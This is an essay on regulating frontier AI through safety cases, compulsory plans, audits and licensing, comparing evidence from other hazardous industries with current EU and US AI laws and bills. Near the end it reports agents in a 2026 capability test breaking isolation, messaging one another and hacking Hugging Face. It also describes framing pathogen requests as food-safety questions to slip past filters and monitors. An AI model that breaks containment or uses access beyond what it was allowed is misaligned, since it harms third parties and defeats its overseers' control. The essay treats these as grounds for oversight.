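Knowing more about a danger does not make a company want to reduce it. Suppose it would cost a developer $5 million to study a danger properly, and then $50 million to delay a release and add safeguards. If only money mattered, the developer would neither do the study nor add the safeguards.

In Coglianese and Lazer's model, the regulator needs two penalties. The expected penalty for ignoring the plan must exceed $50 million, or the developer will do the study and carry on as before. The expected penalty for skipping the study must exceed $55 million, or the developer will avoid both costs. An expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so if the regulator detects one failure in ten, the fine for skipping the study would have to exceed $550 million.

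Sometimes a duty to plan is enough. Massachusetts requires factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out the plan. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Using fewer chemicals can save a factory money, whereas holding back a profitable AI model usually costs its developer money, so a duty to plan would change AI developers' behaviour much less.

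The opposite mistake is to make companies act on the dangers they find without making them look for any. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a firm that sees a 10 per cent chance that a study will save it $1 million, which makes the study worth $100,000 to the firm. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the study will reveal a danger the government will make the firm spend $2 million to fix, the expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off skipping the study. A law that made AI developers act on alarming test results, but left the testing to them, would similarly favour the developers that tested least.

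Even with both duties in place, the company controls most of the evidence. It may omit a hazard from its plan if an inspector is unlikely to notice it, especially if the hazard is expensive to fix. This seems to be the most serious weakness of management rules, because the company's superior knowledge is the reason for using them. This weakness also makes whistleblower protection important.

Outside review is the obvious remedy, but food regulators found it difficult to carry out. Three years after the Food and Drug Administration introduced management rules for fish processors, most of the processors' plans did not comply. The agency inspected each processor about once a year, and on about half of those visits the product line chosen for inspection was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could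 not judge whether a plan was well designed. Two of its largest offices estimated they would need up to five more years to review all the plans they were responsible for.

A regulator can also require its approval before a company uses its plan. Coglianese and Lazer think this is more useful when the standard for a good plan is unclear, when companies may treat planning as a formality, and when officials have expertise to share. The regulator's work grows with the number of plans. The US rules on chemical accidents covered more than 15,000 facilities under one agency and 25,000 under another, far too many for officials to approve each plan. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, and nobody has yet settled what an adequate plan contains. By these criteria, prior approval suits frontier AI better than it suits most industries with management rules, provided the regulator can hire people able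 to judge the plans.

### "Leashes" for AI

Coglianese and Crum apply the theory to AI most fully in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They use "guardrails" for fixed rules about how a technology must work, and "leashes" for management rules, which allow flexibility but require human oversight. They argue that AI has too many uses for a regulator to specify how to make each one safe. Instead, a company would document what its system is for and how it could fail, have testers attack it, monitor it after release and open its records to regulators or auditors.

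Coglianese and Crum give the example of a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but could not classify her correctly, and the human supervisor was allegedly watching television on her phone. They suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked the company for more testing at night. Nobody can know whether that would have prevented the death, but the example shows what a reviewer can add to a company's own plan.

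Coglianese and Crum's argument is stronger against detailed rules for all of AI than against a fixed limit on one extreme danger. A regulator can forbid the release of a model that gives a stated amount of help with a pathogen without foreseeing every use of a chatbot. Coglianese and Crum accept that some fixed rules can be combined with a management system. For instance, they suggest the law could require a chatbot to give crisis line details when someone asks how to harm themselves.

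They would also make the requirements stricter for more dangerous systems and for those with a bad record. The stricter versions could include more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results or even "regulator approval of the AI firm's management plan". Requiring this approval would bring their proposal close to licensing, except that the regulator would approve how the company manages risk, so a company with an approved plan might release several models under it without asking again. They concede that companies may "go through the motions" unless somebody audits them.

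### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

The most demanding form of management rule is the safety case, which Britain made compulsory for offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha disaster.

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea removed a safety valve from one of two pumps for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. That evening the other pump failed. The night shift did not know that the valve was missing and started the first pump. Gas escaped and exploded. The platform's walls could resist fire but not a blast. Its fire pumps were on manual control to protect divers, and nobody could reach the pumps to start them. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping into the connected pipelines, which fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people, many of them from smoke as they waited in the accommodation block for rescue.

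Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. The platform had a permit system to tell each shift which equipment was out of use, but staff routinely neglected it. A government inspector had visited weeks before the disaster and missed the problem. A consultant had warned the owner, Occidental, that a large gas fire could destroy the platform, but managers considered such a fire too unlikely to act on. Cullen concluded that checking platforms against detailed rules did not make anyone consider how a whole platform could fail. He recommended safety cases, and regulations made in 1992 required them.

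The operator must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluate the risks, and describe its safeguards and management system. It must also show that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. In British law, this means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Suppose a platform has 20 years left to run, and a blast wall would halve its one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an explosion that kills 50 people. The wall would save an expected 50 × 0.00005 × 20 = 0.05 lives. British officials value a prevented death at roughly £2 million in such calculations, so the benefit is about £100,000. The operator would probably have to build the wall if it cost £300,000, three times the benefit, but not if it cost £5 million.

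The regulator can refuse to accept the safety case, and so keep the platform idle, if the operator has overlooked a serious hazard, supported its claims poorly or rejected a reasonable safeguard. Once the regulator accepts the case, the operator commits an offence if it departs from the arrangements it described. It must revise the case before major changes and review it thoroughly at least every five years. The operator, rather than the state, remains responsible for safety.

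### When the safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger that had existed in the design for decades. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they set out only to document its safety. BAE left many hazards unresolved and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without examining it properly. A careful analysis would probably have found the fault, but the safety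 case instead did harm by reassuring the people who relied on it.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change how they were written. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", to discourage authors from starting with the conclusion that the equipment is safe. He said they should be short, easy to understand, and written by people who know the equipment instead of outside consultants. He also called for an independent authority for military airworthiness, which the government set up in 2010. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, has since recommended that analysts try to show that a system is unsafe, because people asked to prove that it is safe tend to look for evidence that supports that conclusion.

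The Nimrod case is a close warning for AI. A developer would have to pay somebody to write a long technical argument about a product it badly wants to release, and an outside adviser with a commercial relationship to the developer might be its only other reader. The case doesn't show that the offshore system fails, since the Ministry of Defence both operated the aircraft and oversaw its safety.

### The pathogen finding in a safety case

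In the hypothetical pathogen case, the developer would start with a claim, such as that customers using the model on the company's servers will not get enough help to make a serious outbreak materially more likely. It would then divide this into smaller claims that evidence could support or undermine. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes several ways to argue that an AI system is safe. The simplest is to argue that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. The developer's test results rule out this argument, so it has to argue that its safeguards are strong enough.

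Suppose a developer shows that its filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and that its monitoring catches nine in ten of those that get through. If the two fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and an attacker making 100 attempts from new accounts has about a 10 per cent chance of success. The regulator should ask whether one trick, such as presenting the request as a question about food safety, defeats both. If the tricks that beat the filter also beat the monitoring, one attempt in 100 succeeds, and the attacker's chance rises to about 63 per cent. Treating linked failures as independent also helped leave Fukushima unprepared.

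The developer still cannot show how much the model would help someone who got past the safeguards. In a safety case, that is a gap in the developer's argument, and the regulator could refuse to accept the case until the developer had filled it. The developer could instead make a more modest claim and offer the model's advanced biology capabilities only to laboratories it has checked.

The British test of reasonable practicability helps here because the regulator can apply part of it without knowing the total risk. If restricting detailed virology would cost the developer little, the regulator can insist on it even when nobody can say how likely an attack is. But the test is much less useful once the developer has adopted every affordable safeguard. The regulator then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which requires a limit and some way to measure the risk against it.

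A safety case resembles the licence application described earlier, but the developer chooses the argument and the tests. This suits a technology for which officials have no standard test.

### AI laws already in force or enacted

No AI law yet requires a safety case that a regulator must accept before release. Existing laws mostly require the developer to write a plan, publish some of it and follow it.

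The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test such a model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Much of the detail is in a code of practice from July 2025, which developers may sign to help show that they comply. Signatories define in advance which risks they will accept, commit not to proceed if a model exceeds them, and normally report to the EU's AI Office before release. In many cases, they also bring in independent evaluators.

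Under EU rules, developers write their own plans, set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and don't need approval from the AI Office. But since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, but no official or auditor decides whether it is good enough. They must also report on each new frontier model when they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million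 per violation, far less than a delayed release could cost a large developer.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an early draft of federal legislation included many provisions from these three state laws.

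The California and New York laws differ from due diligence mainly in being compulsory. Under both, the company identifies the risks, chooses the safeguards and decides whether they suffice, while the state can punish it for publishing nothing, breaking its own promises or misleading the public. This is an improvement on voluntary promises, which a company can drop when they become inconvenient. But a company can comply by faithfully following a weak framework.

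### The FRONTIER Act

An outside auditor can check whether a company followed its plan or whether the plan was good enough. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill (H.R. 9925), provides for both checks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored it.

A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it complied. It would also have to register before developing or operating a frontier model. The company would only have to pay a fee and give details such as its address and owners, so registration would not be a licence.

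A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, examine the model's use inside the company as well as its release, and report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it was responding. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the developer had ignored its warning about the problem.

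These provisions address some of the failures in the Nimrod case, since the developer could not keep an unfavourable report to itself. But the verifier would still have an interest in keeping a valuable client, and Coglianese and Lazer warned that auditors whom companies choose and pay have a reason to be lenient. The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing their licence would be the main check on them.

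The verifier's standard is more permissive than it may sound, because the FRONTIER Act treats a developer as having mitigated the risk acceptably if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The invented firm in the liability example, whose model had an expected harm of $10 billion, could pass if the expected benefits were $20 billion. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, are not allowed to use economic benefits to justify less than adequate protection. The Commerce Department could also raise the computing threshold for covered models but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained more efficiently could fall outside the law.

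The bill would also require a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk from a model to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November.

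### A kill switch and a judge's order

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, is narrower. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* says the bill covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from such a system.

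Accounts of the bill differ on when the government could use the switch. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says the Department of Homeland Security could act against a system that "can cause" catastrophic harm, whereas Tom's Hardware says the power applies when a deployed model causes such harm. The difference is crucial for a pandemic, because shutting down the model after an attack would not contain the pathogen. A shutdown is more useful against a system still carrying out a cyberattack, provided nobody has copied its weights.

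The AI developer Anthropic confirmed in October 2026 that it was circulating its own draft bill in Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo regular review by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that developers could pay the evaluators directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Anthropic (2026) had already said in its June policy framework that complying with federal rules should not by itself protect a developer from liability under state law.

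The draft would let the government halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and no other federal agency could act alone to stop the model.

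Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from officials who act for political reasons, which matters to a company that the government forced to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. But the requirement could delay action when a model is already spreading through other people's computers. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first and defend the decision afterwards, which seems better suited to an emergency.

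| Law or bill | Main duty | Who judges | Timing of review | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risk | The developer, then the European Commission | Report normally before release; Commission may review later | The Commission may restrict or withdraw it |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework | The developer; the state enforces its promises | After a suspected violation | None; financial penalties |
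| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | The developer; the state enforces its promises | After a suspected violation | None; financial penalties |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same, with an audit | The developer and an outside auditor | Every year | None; financial penalties |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Follow a framework that meets federal minimums | Auditors, licensed verifiers and the Commerce Department | Audits yearly; verifiers' reports at least every six months | The Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk |
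| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Keep the ability to shut the system down | The Department of Homeland Security | When a danger or harm appears | The Department of Homeland Security |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Test, publish a safety plan and accept evaluation | Registered evaluators, the Commerce Department and a judge | Periodically | A federal judge, for imminent risk |

The limit of 50 deaths or $1 billion, which also appears in the FRONTIER Act and in California's law, is an incomplete risk threshold because it sets how bad the harm must be but not how likely. A one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance of killing 51 people could both count, depending on how officials or judges interpreted words such as "foreseeable" and "imminent".

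In the pathogen case, a developer under any of these laws or bills could probably release the model next month. A very large developer's verifier might learn of the test result in time and object, and under the FRONTIER Act the government would receive the verifier's report. But the bill does not require the developer to follow the verifier's advice, and it leaves later rules to decide when corrective action is mandatory. To block the release, the Commerce Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk from tests that show only that the model may help. Under a British-style safety case, that uncertainty would be a reason for the regulator to refuse permission.

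## Whether firms' own risk management reduces serious harm

Every arrangement described so far relies on companies to find at least some of their own dangers and act on them. Due diligence relies on this almost entirely, and even a licensing authority mostly reads evidence that the applicant has collected. If companies manage their risks well without needing permission, licensing adds delay for little gain. Researchers have tested whether companies do this in chemical works, food plants and clothing factories, mostly by counting harms that happen every year.

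### Compulsory plans for factories and juice makers

The most encouraging evidence comes from laws that make planning compulsory. In the 1990s, 14 US states required manufacturers to review how they used toxic chemicals and to set goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 plants and compared changes over time at those covered by such laws with changes at those elsewhere, because a recession or a cheaper solvent would affect both groups. Plants required to plan cut the total weight of their toxic releases by more, and they were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste.

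This is good evidence that a duty to plan can change what companies do, though the states were not a random sample. States that pass such laws may also have voters and officials who press factories in other ways. Total weight is a rough measure of danger, since a kilogram of mild solvent counts as much as a kilogram of deadly gas.

The plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* found that when state programmes gave regulators more power to monitor pollution, reported releases could go up or down, depending on how well regulators could verify the reports. A fall in reported releases may therefore be partly due to a change in how companies report.

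Harm can be measured more directly in food safety, because doctors and health departments count the illnesses. The FDA made juice processors adopt hazard plans similar to those in meat plants. *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) uses national outbreak records from 1998 to 2008 to estimate that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year, and judges that its benefits compare favourably with its cost.

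But besides requiring a plan, the juice rule made processors treat their juice to cut the most dangerous germs 100,000-fold, which most could do by pasteurising it. In the National Academies' terms, this added a limit on results to a management rule, and the estimate can't separate the effects of the two.

Raw oysters show what happens when no such treatment is in use. The Mercatus Center, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, argues in *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* that the FDA's seafood plans failed because oyster sellers had no step in their process that could remove the contamination. Illnesses from oysters almost doubled by 2011. We can't tell from that count what would have happened without the rule, and warmer seas or better reporting could explain part of the rise. Still, the explanation is convincing, because a plan can only apply remedies that exist. The developer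 in the pathogen case would be in the same position if users could defeat every filter it knew how to build. However good its plan, the only effective measure in it would be to withhold the model.

### What happened when companies volunteered

The evidence is weaker for schemes that companies choose to join. From 2000 to 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency ran Performance Track, which it called its flagship voluntary programme, and 783 facilities joined. They promised to do more than the law required. In return, the agency praised them publicly, gave them low priority for routine inspections and reduced some of their paperwork.

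For *Performance Track's Postmortem*, Coglianese and Nash (2014) studied the programme's membership records and the EPA's screening of applicants, compared five members with five similar facilities outside the programme, and surveyed a much larger group. They found little evidence that members performed better than similar plants. Members stood out mainly because they valued government recognition and sought contact with their communities, so Coglianese and Nash called them "extroverts" rather than leaders. Five pairs are too few to rule out a modest improvement, but the EPA had claimed a large one and could not demonstrate it.

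In *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition*, Coglianese and Nash reached similar conclusions about the workplace-safety scheme that the agency used as a model for Performance Track. Such schemes are also hard to expand, as Eric Biber, a law professor, explained in a review for Jotwell. Few companies will join unless the rewards are substantial, but an agency can justify substantial rewards only by demanding a lot of companies, which deters them from joining.

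Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, is a closer match for due diligence. The industry's trade association launched it in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. Its codes contain more than 100 management practices, on matters such as pollution, accidents and relations with neighbours, but set no level of pollution or safety that a company must reach. One of the association's directors described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". For more than a decade, companies assessed their own progress and no outsider had to check it.

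King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, by tracking toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size and type. Companies with relatively dirty plants were more likely to join the program. After joining, members improved more slowly than companies that stayed out, although the industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half.

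When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not sped up its members' progress than that it had slowed it.

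Companies choose whether to join, which can bias all such comparisons. If a company joins because it has a stubborn pollution problem, its slow progress will make the programme look worse than it is. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to avoid this bias by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Responsible Care then costs Dow less to join, because it has to do some of the work anyway, but the pressure in New Jersey does not directly affect its plant in Louisiana. Such differences let them estimate how membership itself affected pollution at plants like the one in Louisiana. The method would fail if cleaner techniques spread easily between plants, so they ran statistical checks for that.

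Their final estimate, from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, was that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset about four years of that decline.

### Why the same programme may have prevented accidents

The two economists then used a similar method to study accidents and got the opposite result. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about 69 per cent of accidents that killed somebody or put at least three people in hospital.

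Before adjustment, member plants had more accidents than other plants, with 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. The benefit of membership appears only after adjusting for the kinds of companies that joined. The presentation of the study, *Does industry self‐regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, gives these estimates for member plants.

| Accidents per 100 member plants a year | With membership | If the same plants had not joined |
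|---|---|---|
| All reported accidents | 1.32 | 4.31 |
| Process accidents, or accidents linked to breaches of the codes | 0.95 | 6.70 |
| Fatal accidents | 0.50 | 1.10 |

The last column cannot be right. Process accidents and breaches of the codes are a subset of all accidents, so they cannot be more frequent than the total. The model's estimates of what would have happened without the programme are evidently imprecise. The first two reductions are also significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than usual, and the reduction in deaths is not significant. Matching members with similar non-members instead gives an estimate of 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants a year, which would be a fall of roughly 30 per cent. Responsible Care probably reduced accidents, but the 69 per cent figure deserves little weight.

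Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a sensible explanation for the difference between pollution and accidents. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its staff and raises its insurance costs. Managers can prevent some explosions fairly cheaply by being careful, and workers have good reason to help. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and the benefit goes mostly to people outside the plant. Under this explanation, voluntary programmes work when they remind companies of something already in their interest.

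Frontier AI poses both kinds of danger. A developer has strong reasons of its own to prevent the theft of its model, which may be its most valuable property. Refusing to sell a profitable model because a stranger might misuse it is more like cutting pollution, because the company bears the cost while other people get most of the benefit. The pathogen case therefore resembles the part of the chemical industry's record where voluntary management did badly.

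Outside certification is the usual proposal for strengthening voluntary schemes, and Responsible Care made it compulsory in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are uncommon, so the study could have missed a small benefit, but relying on certification to make a voluntary programme effective would require better evidence.

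The programme did seem to protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry created its self-regulatory body. Companies can therefore gain from belonging to a scheme even if they do not reduce their pollution.

### Peer inspection in nuclear power

Defenders of self-regulation have a much better example in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American electricity companies founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include engineers borrowed from other companies, inspect each plant about every two years. INPO gives the plant a confidential grade and shows the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face his peers. The industry's insurer considers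 the grades when it sets premiums.

The political scientist Joseph Rees described the system in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. His main explanation, reflected in the title, was that Three Mile Island had shown the companies that one bad accident anywhere could close all their plants, so each had a reason to care how the others were run. They also had little reason to keep safety lessons secret, since most sold electricity in protected local markets. Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to around one in the early 1990s.

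But peer pressure did not always work. INPO's inspectors repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, but its owner did not fix the problems. In 1987 the NRC, the licensing authority, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management was at fault, and senior executives left.

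Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A company could ignore INPO's advice, but it knew that the NRC could shut down its plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown after its own inspection. They think the threat of NRC action may explain why INPO succeeded where Responsible Care did not.

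INPO's record is persuasive but not conclusive, because every US reactor belonged to INPO, leaving none for comparison, and the NRC was tightening its own rules at the same time. Inspectors from both organisations also missed corrosion for years at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

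Frontier AI developers, like the nuclear companies, are few and share a reputation. Unlike those companies, they compete fiercely for the same customers, and no US authority can shut them down for running a model badly, whereas the NRC could and did shut down Peach Bottom. A peer inspectorate for AI could well be useful, but INPO's history supports having one alongside a licensing authority.

### Human-rights diligence and cosmetic compliance

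Most evidence on human-rights due diligence concerns whether companies do it at all. A 2020 study for the European Commission surveyed 334 companies. Just over a third said they examined all their effects on human rights and the environment, and about another third said they examined only certain areas. Most of those that did any diligence stopped at their direct suppliers, although many of the worst abuses occur further down the supply chain. Companies that ignore human rights were probably less likely to answer the survey, so the true figures may have been lower.

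The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, which scores large companies on what they publish, found in the same year that nearly half of the companies it assessed scored zero on every measure of due diligence. Some companies might carry out due diligence that they don't publish. Others might overstate what they do, which is the concern of the Australian legal scholar Ingrid Landau.

In a 2019 article, Landau warned of "cosmetic compliance", in which companies adopt policies, questionnaires and audits that look like diligence but leave their business unchanged. She drew on earlier research into corporate compliance, which found that courts and regulators may accept such procedures as proof of good conduct. If a judge excuses a company because of its extensive paperwork, other companies learn to produce the same paperwork. We cannot tell from her argument how common cosmetic compliance is, but because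 it can occur, counting the companies that have a policy cannot settle whether diligence works.

The evidence does not yet show whether the newer national laws reduce harm. France has required its largest companies to publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" since 2017, but a 2020 review for its economy ministry found that the state did not have a complete list of the companies the law covered. The first full judgment under the law came only in December 2023, when a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its plan, including the part that identifies and ranks its risks. The order concerned the plan and did not measure what happened to workers at La Poste's subcontractors.

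A federal agency enforces Germany's law. In 2023, the law's first year, the agency checked several hundred companies and fined none of them. Norway's law, in force since 2022, lets members of the public ask a company how it deals with abuses in its supply chain. Figures on inspections, published reports and answered questions show that the laws have made companies do more paperwork, and some of that work may well have helped people. To find out whether it did, researchers would need a comparison like Bennear's, looking at injuries or unpaid wages among suppliers to companies the laws cover and suppliers to companies they don't.

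### Rana Plaza, Brumadinho and the Bangladesh Accord

Two disasters show how private checks can miss a fatal danger or approve it. On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them clothing workers. Auditors for schemes that Western retailers used had visited at least two of the factories inside. They looked mainly at working conditions such as hours and fire exits, and did not assess whether the building was structurally sound. The building's owner had added floors without permission. Cracks appeared in the walls the day before the collapse, and a bank in the building sent its employees home, but factory managers ordered their workers back.

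In the other disaster, the auditors did examine the right danger. On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil, killing 270 people. The mine's owner, Vale, needed an outside firm to declare the dam stable, and the Brazilian branch of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had done so in 2018. Its engineers had calculated a safety margin well below the level experts had recommended. In an internal email, one of them predicted that Vale would press TÜV SÜD to sign even if the dam failed the test. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse.

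Brazilian law required an outside safety review of the dam at Brumadinho, so the collapse was a failure of compulsory review as well as of Vale's own management. The state relied on the sign-off of an auditor that Vale paid. American AI bills under which developers would pay their own evaluators could create the same conflict of interest.

Clothing brands responded to Rana Plaza with a much stronger arrangement, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which some of them signed with two international trade unions in May 2013. More than 200 brands eventually joined. Independent engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and published their findings. The brands had to make sure factories could afford the repairs and to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. If a brand broke its promise, the unions could take it to binding arbitration. They brought two cases, and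 one ended with a brand agreeing to pay $2.3 million.

By the time the first Accord ended in 2018, factories had fixed roughly 85 per cent of the hazards found in the first inspections, including overloaded columns and fire doors that locked. No factory under the Accord has collapsed as Rana Plaza did. In 2017, however, a boiler exploded at an Accord factory and killed 13 people. The Accord did not cover boilers at the time, so its engineers had not inspected it.

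The absence of another building collapse on that scale proves little, because such collapses are rare anywhere and other inspections were going on in Bangladesh during these years. The repairs are better evidence, since private auditors had visited these factories for years without getting them done. The Accord added engineers who did not work for the factory, public reporting of results and a penalty for doing nothing, all through a contract, without a licence or a new statute.

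Its inspectors also had an advantage that AI evaluators lack. Structural engineers know how to calculate whether a column can hold up a roof.

### AI developers' safety frameworks

Outsiders assessing AI developers' risk management have mostly examined what the developers have written. Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which states the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. In late 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, graded 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in other high-hazard industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A framework combining the best features of all 12 would have scored only about 52 per cent.

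The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, published its own ratings in December 2025. The highest overall grade was a C+, and no company did better than a D for its plans to control the most extreme risks. Both organisations think the industry is careless, and they graded companies partly on what they disclose. A careful developer could have a short framework, and a long document can be worthless, as BAE Systems' safety case for the Nimrod was. Developers have also revised their frameworks since the ratings were published. The ratings are a reason to doubt that the frameworks are adequate, but they don't measure how much risk the companies have prevented.

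Competition can also weaken a firm's framework. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. This was the clearest voluntary equivalent of a regulator's refusal to grant a license. In February 2026 the company removed the promise, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

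Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It replaced its promise to stop with published safety goals and regular reports on risk. The argument is reasonable, since a pause by one company does little good if a competitor releases the same capability a month later. But every developer can say the same about the others, so a duty to stop that depends on rivals' behaviour may never take effect. A licensing requirement that covered all developers would remove this excuse, at least within one country.

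In July 2026 one developer's testing itself caused harm. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed on 16 July that it had been hacked. Four days later OpenAI found that its own AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had probably broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages when they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

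OpenAI had a safety framework, and testing for dangerous capabilities is what a diligent company should do. Yet the victim disclosed the break-in before OpenAI had traced it to its own systems. Axios reported that OpenAI afterwards paused part of its training for two weeks, so a company can stop voluntarily once something has gone wrong. We cannot tell from one incident how often such tests fail, but this one shows that a regulator would have to examine how a developer runs its tests as well as their results, and that a licence covering only public release would have come too late.

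### From frequent harms to rare catastrophes

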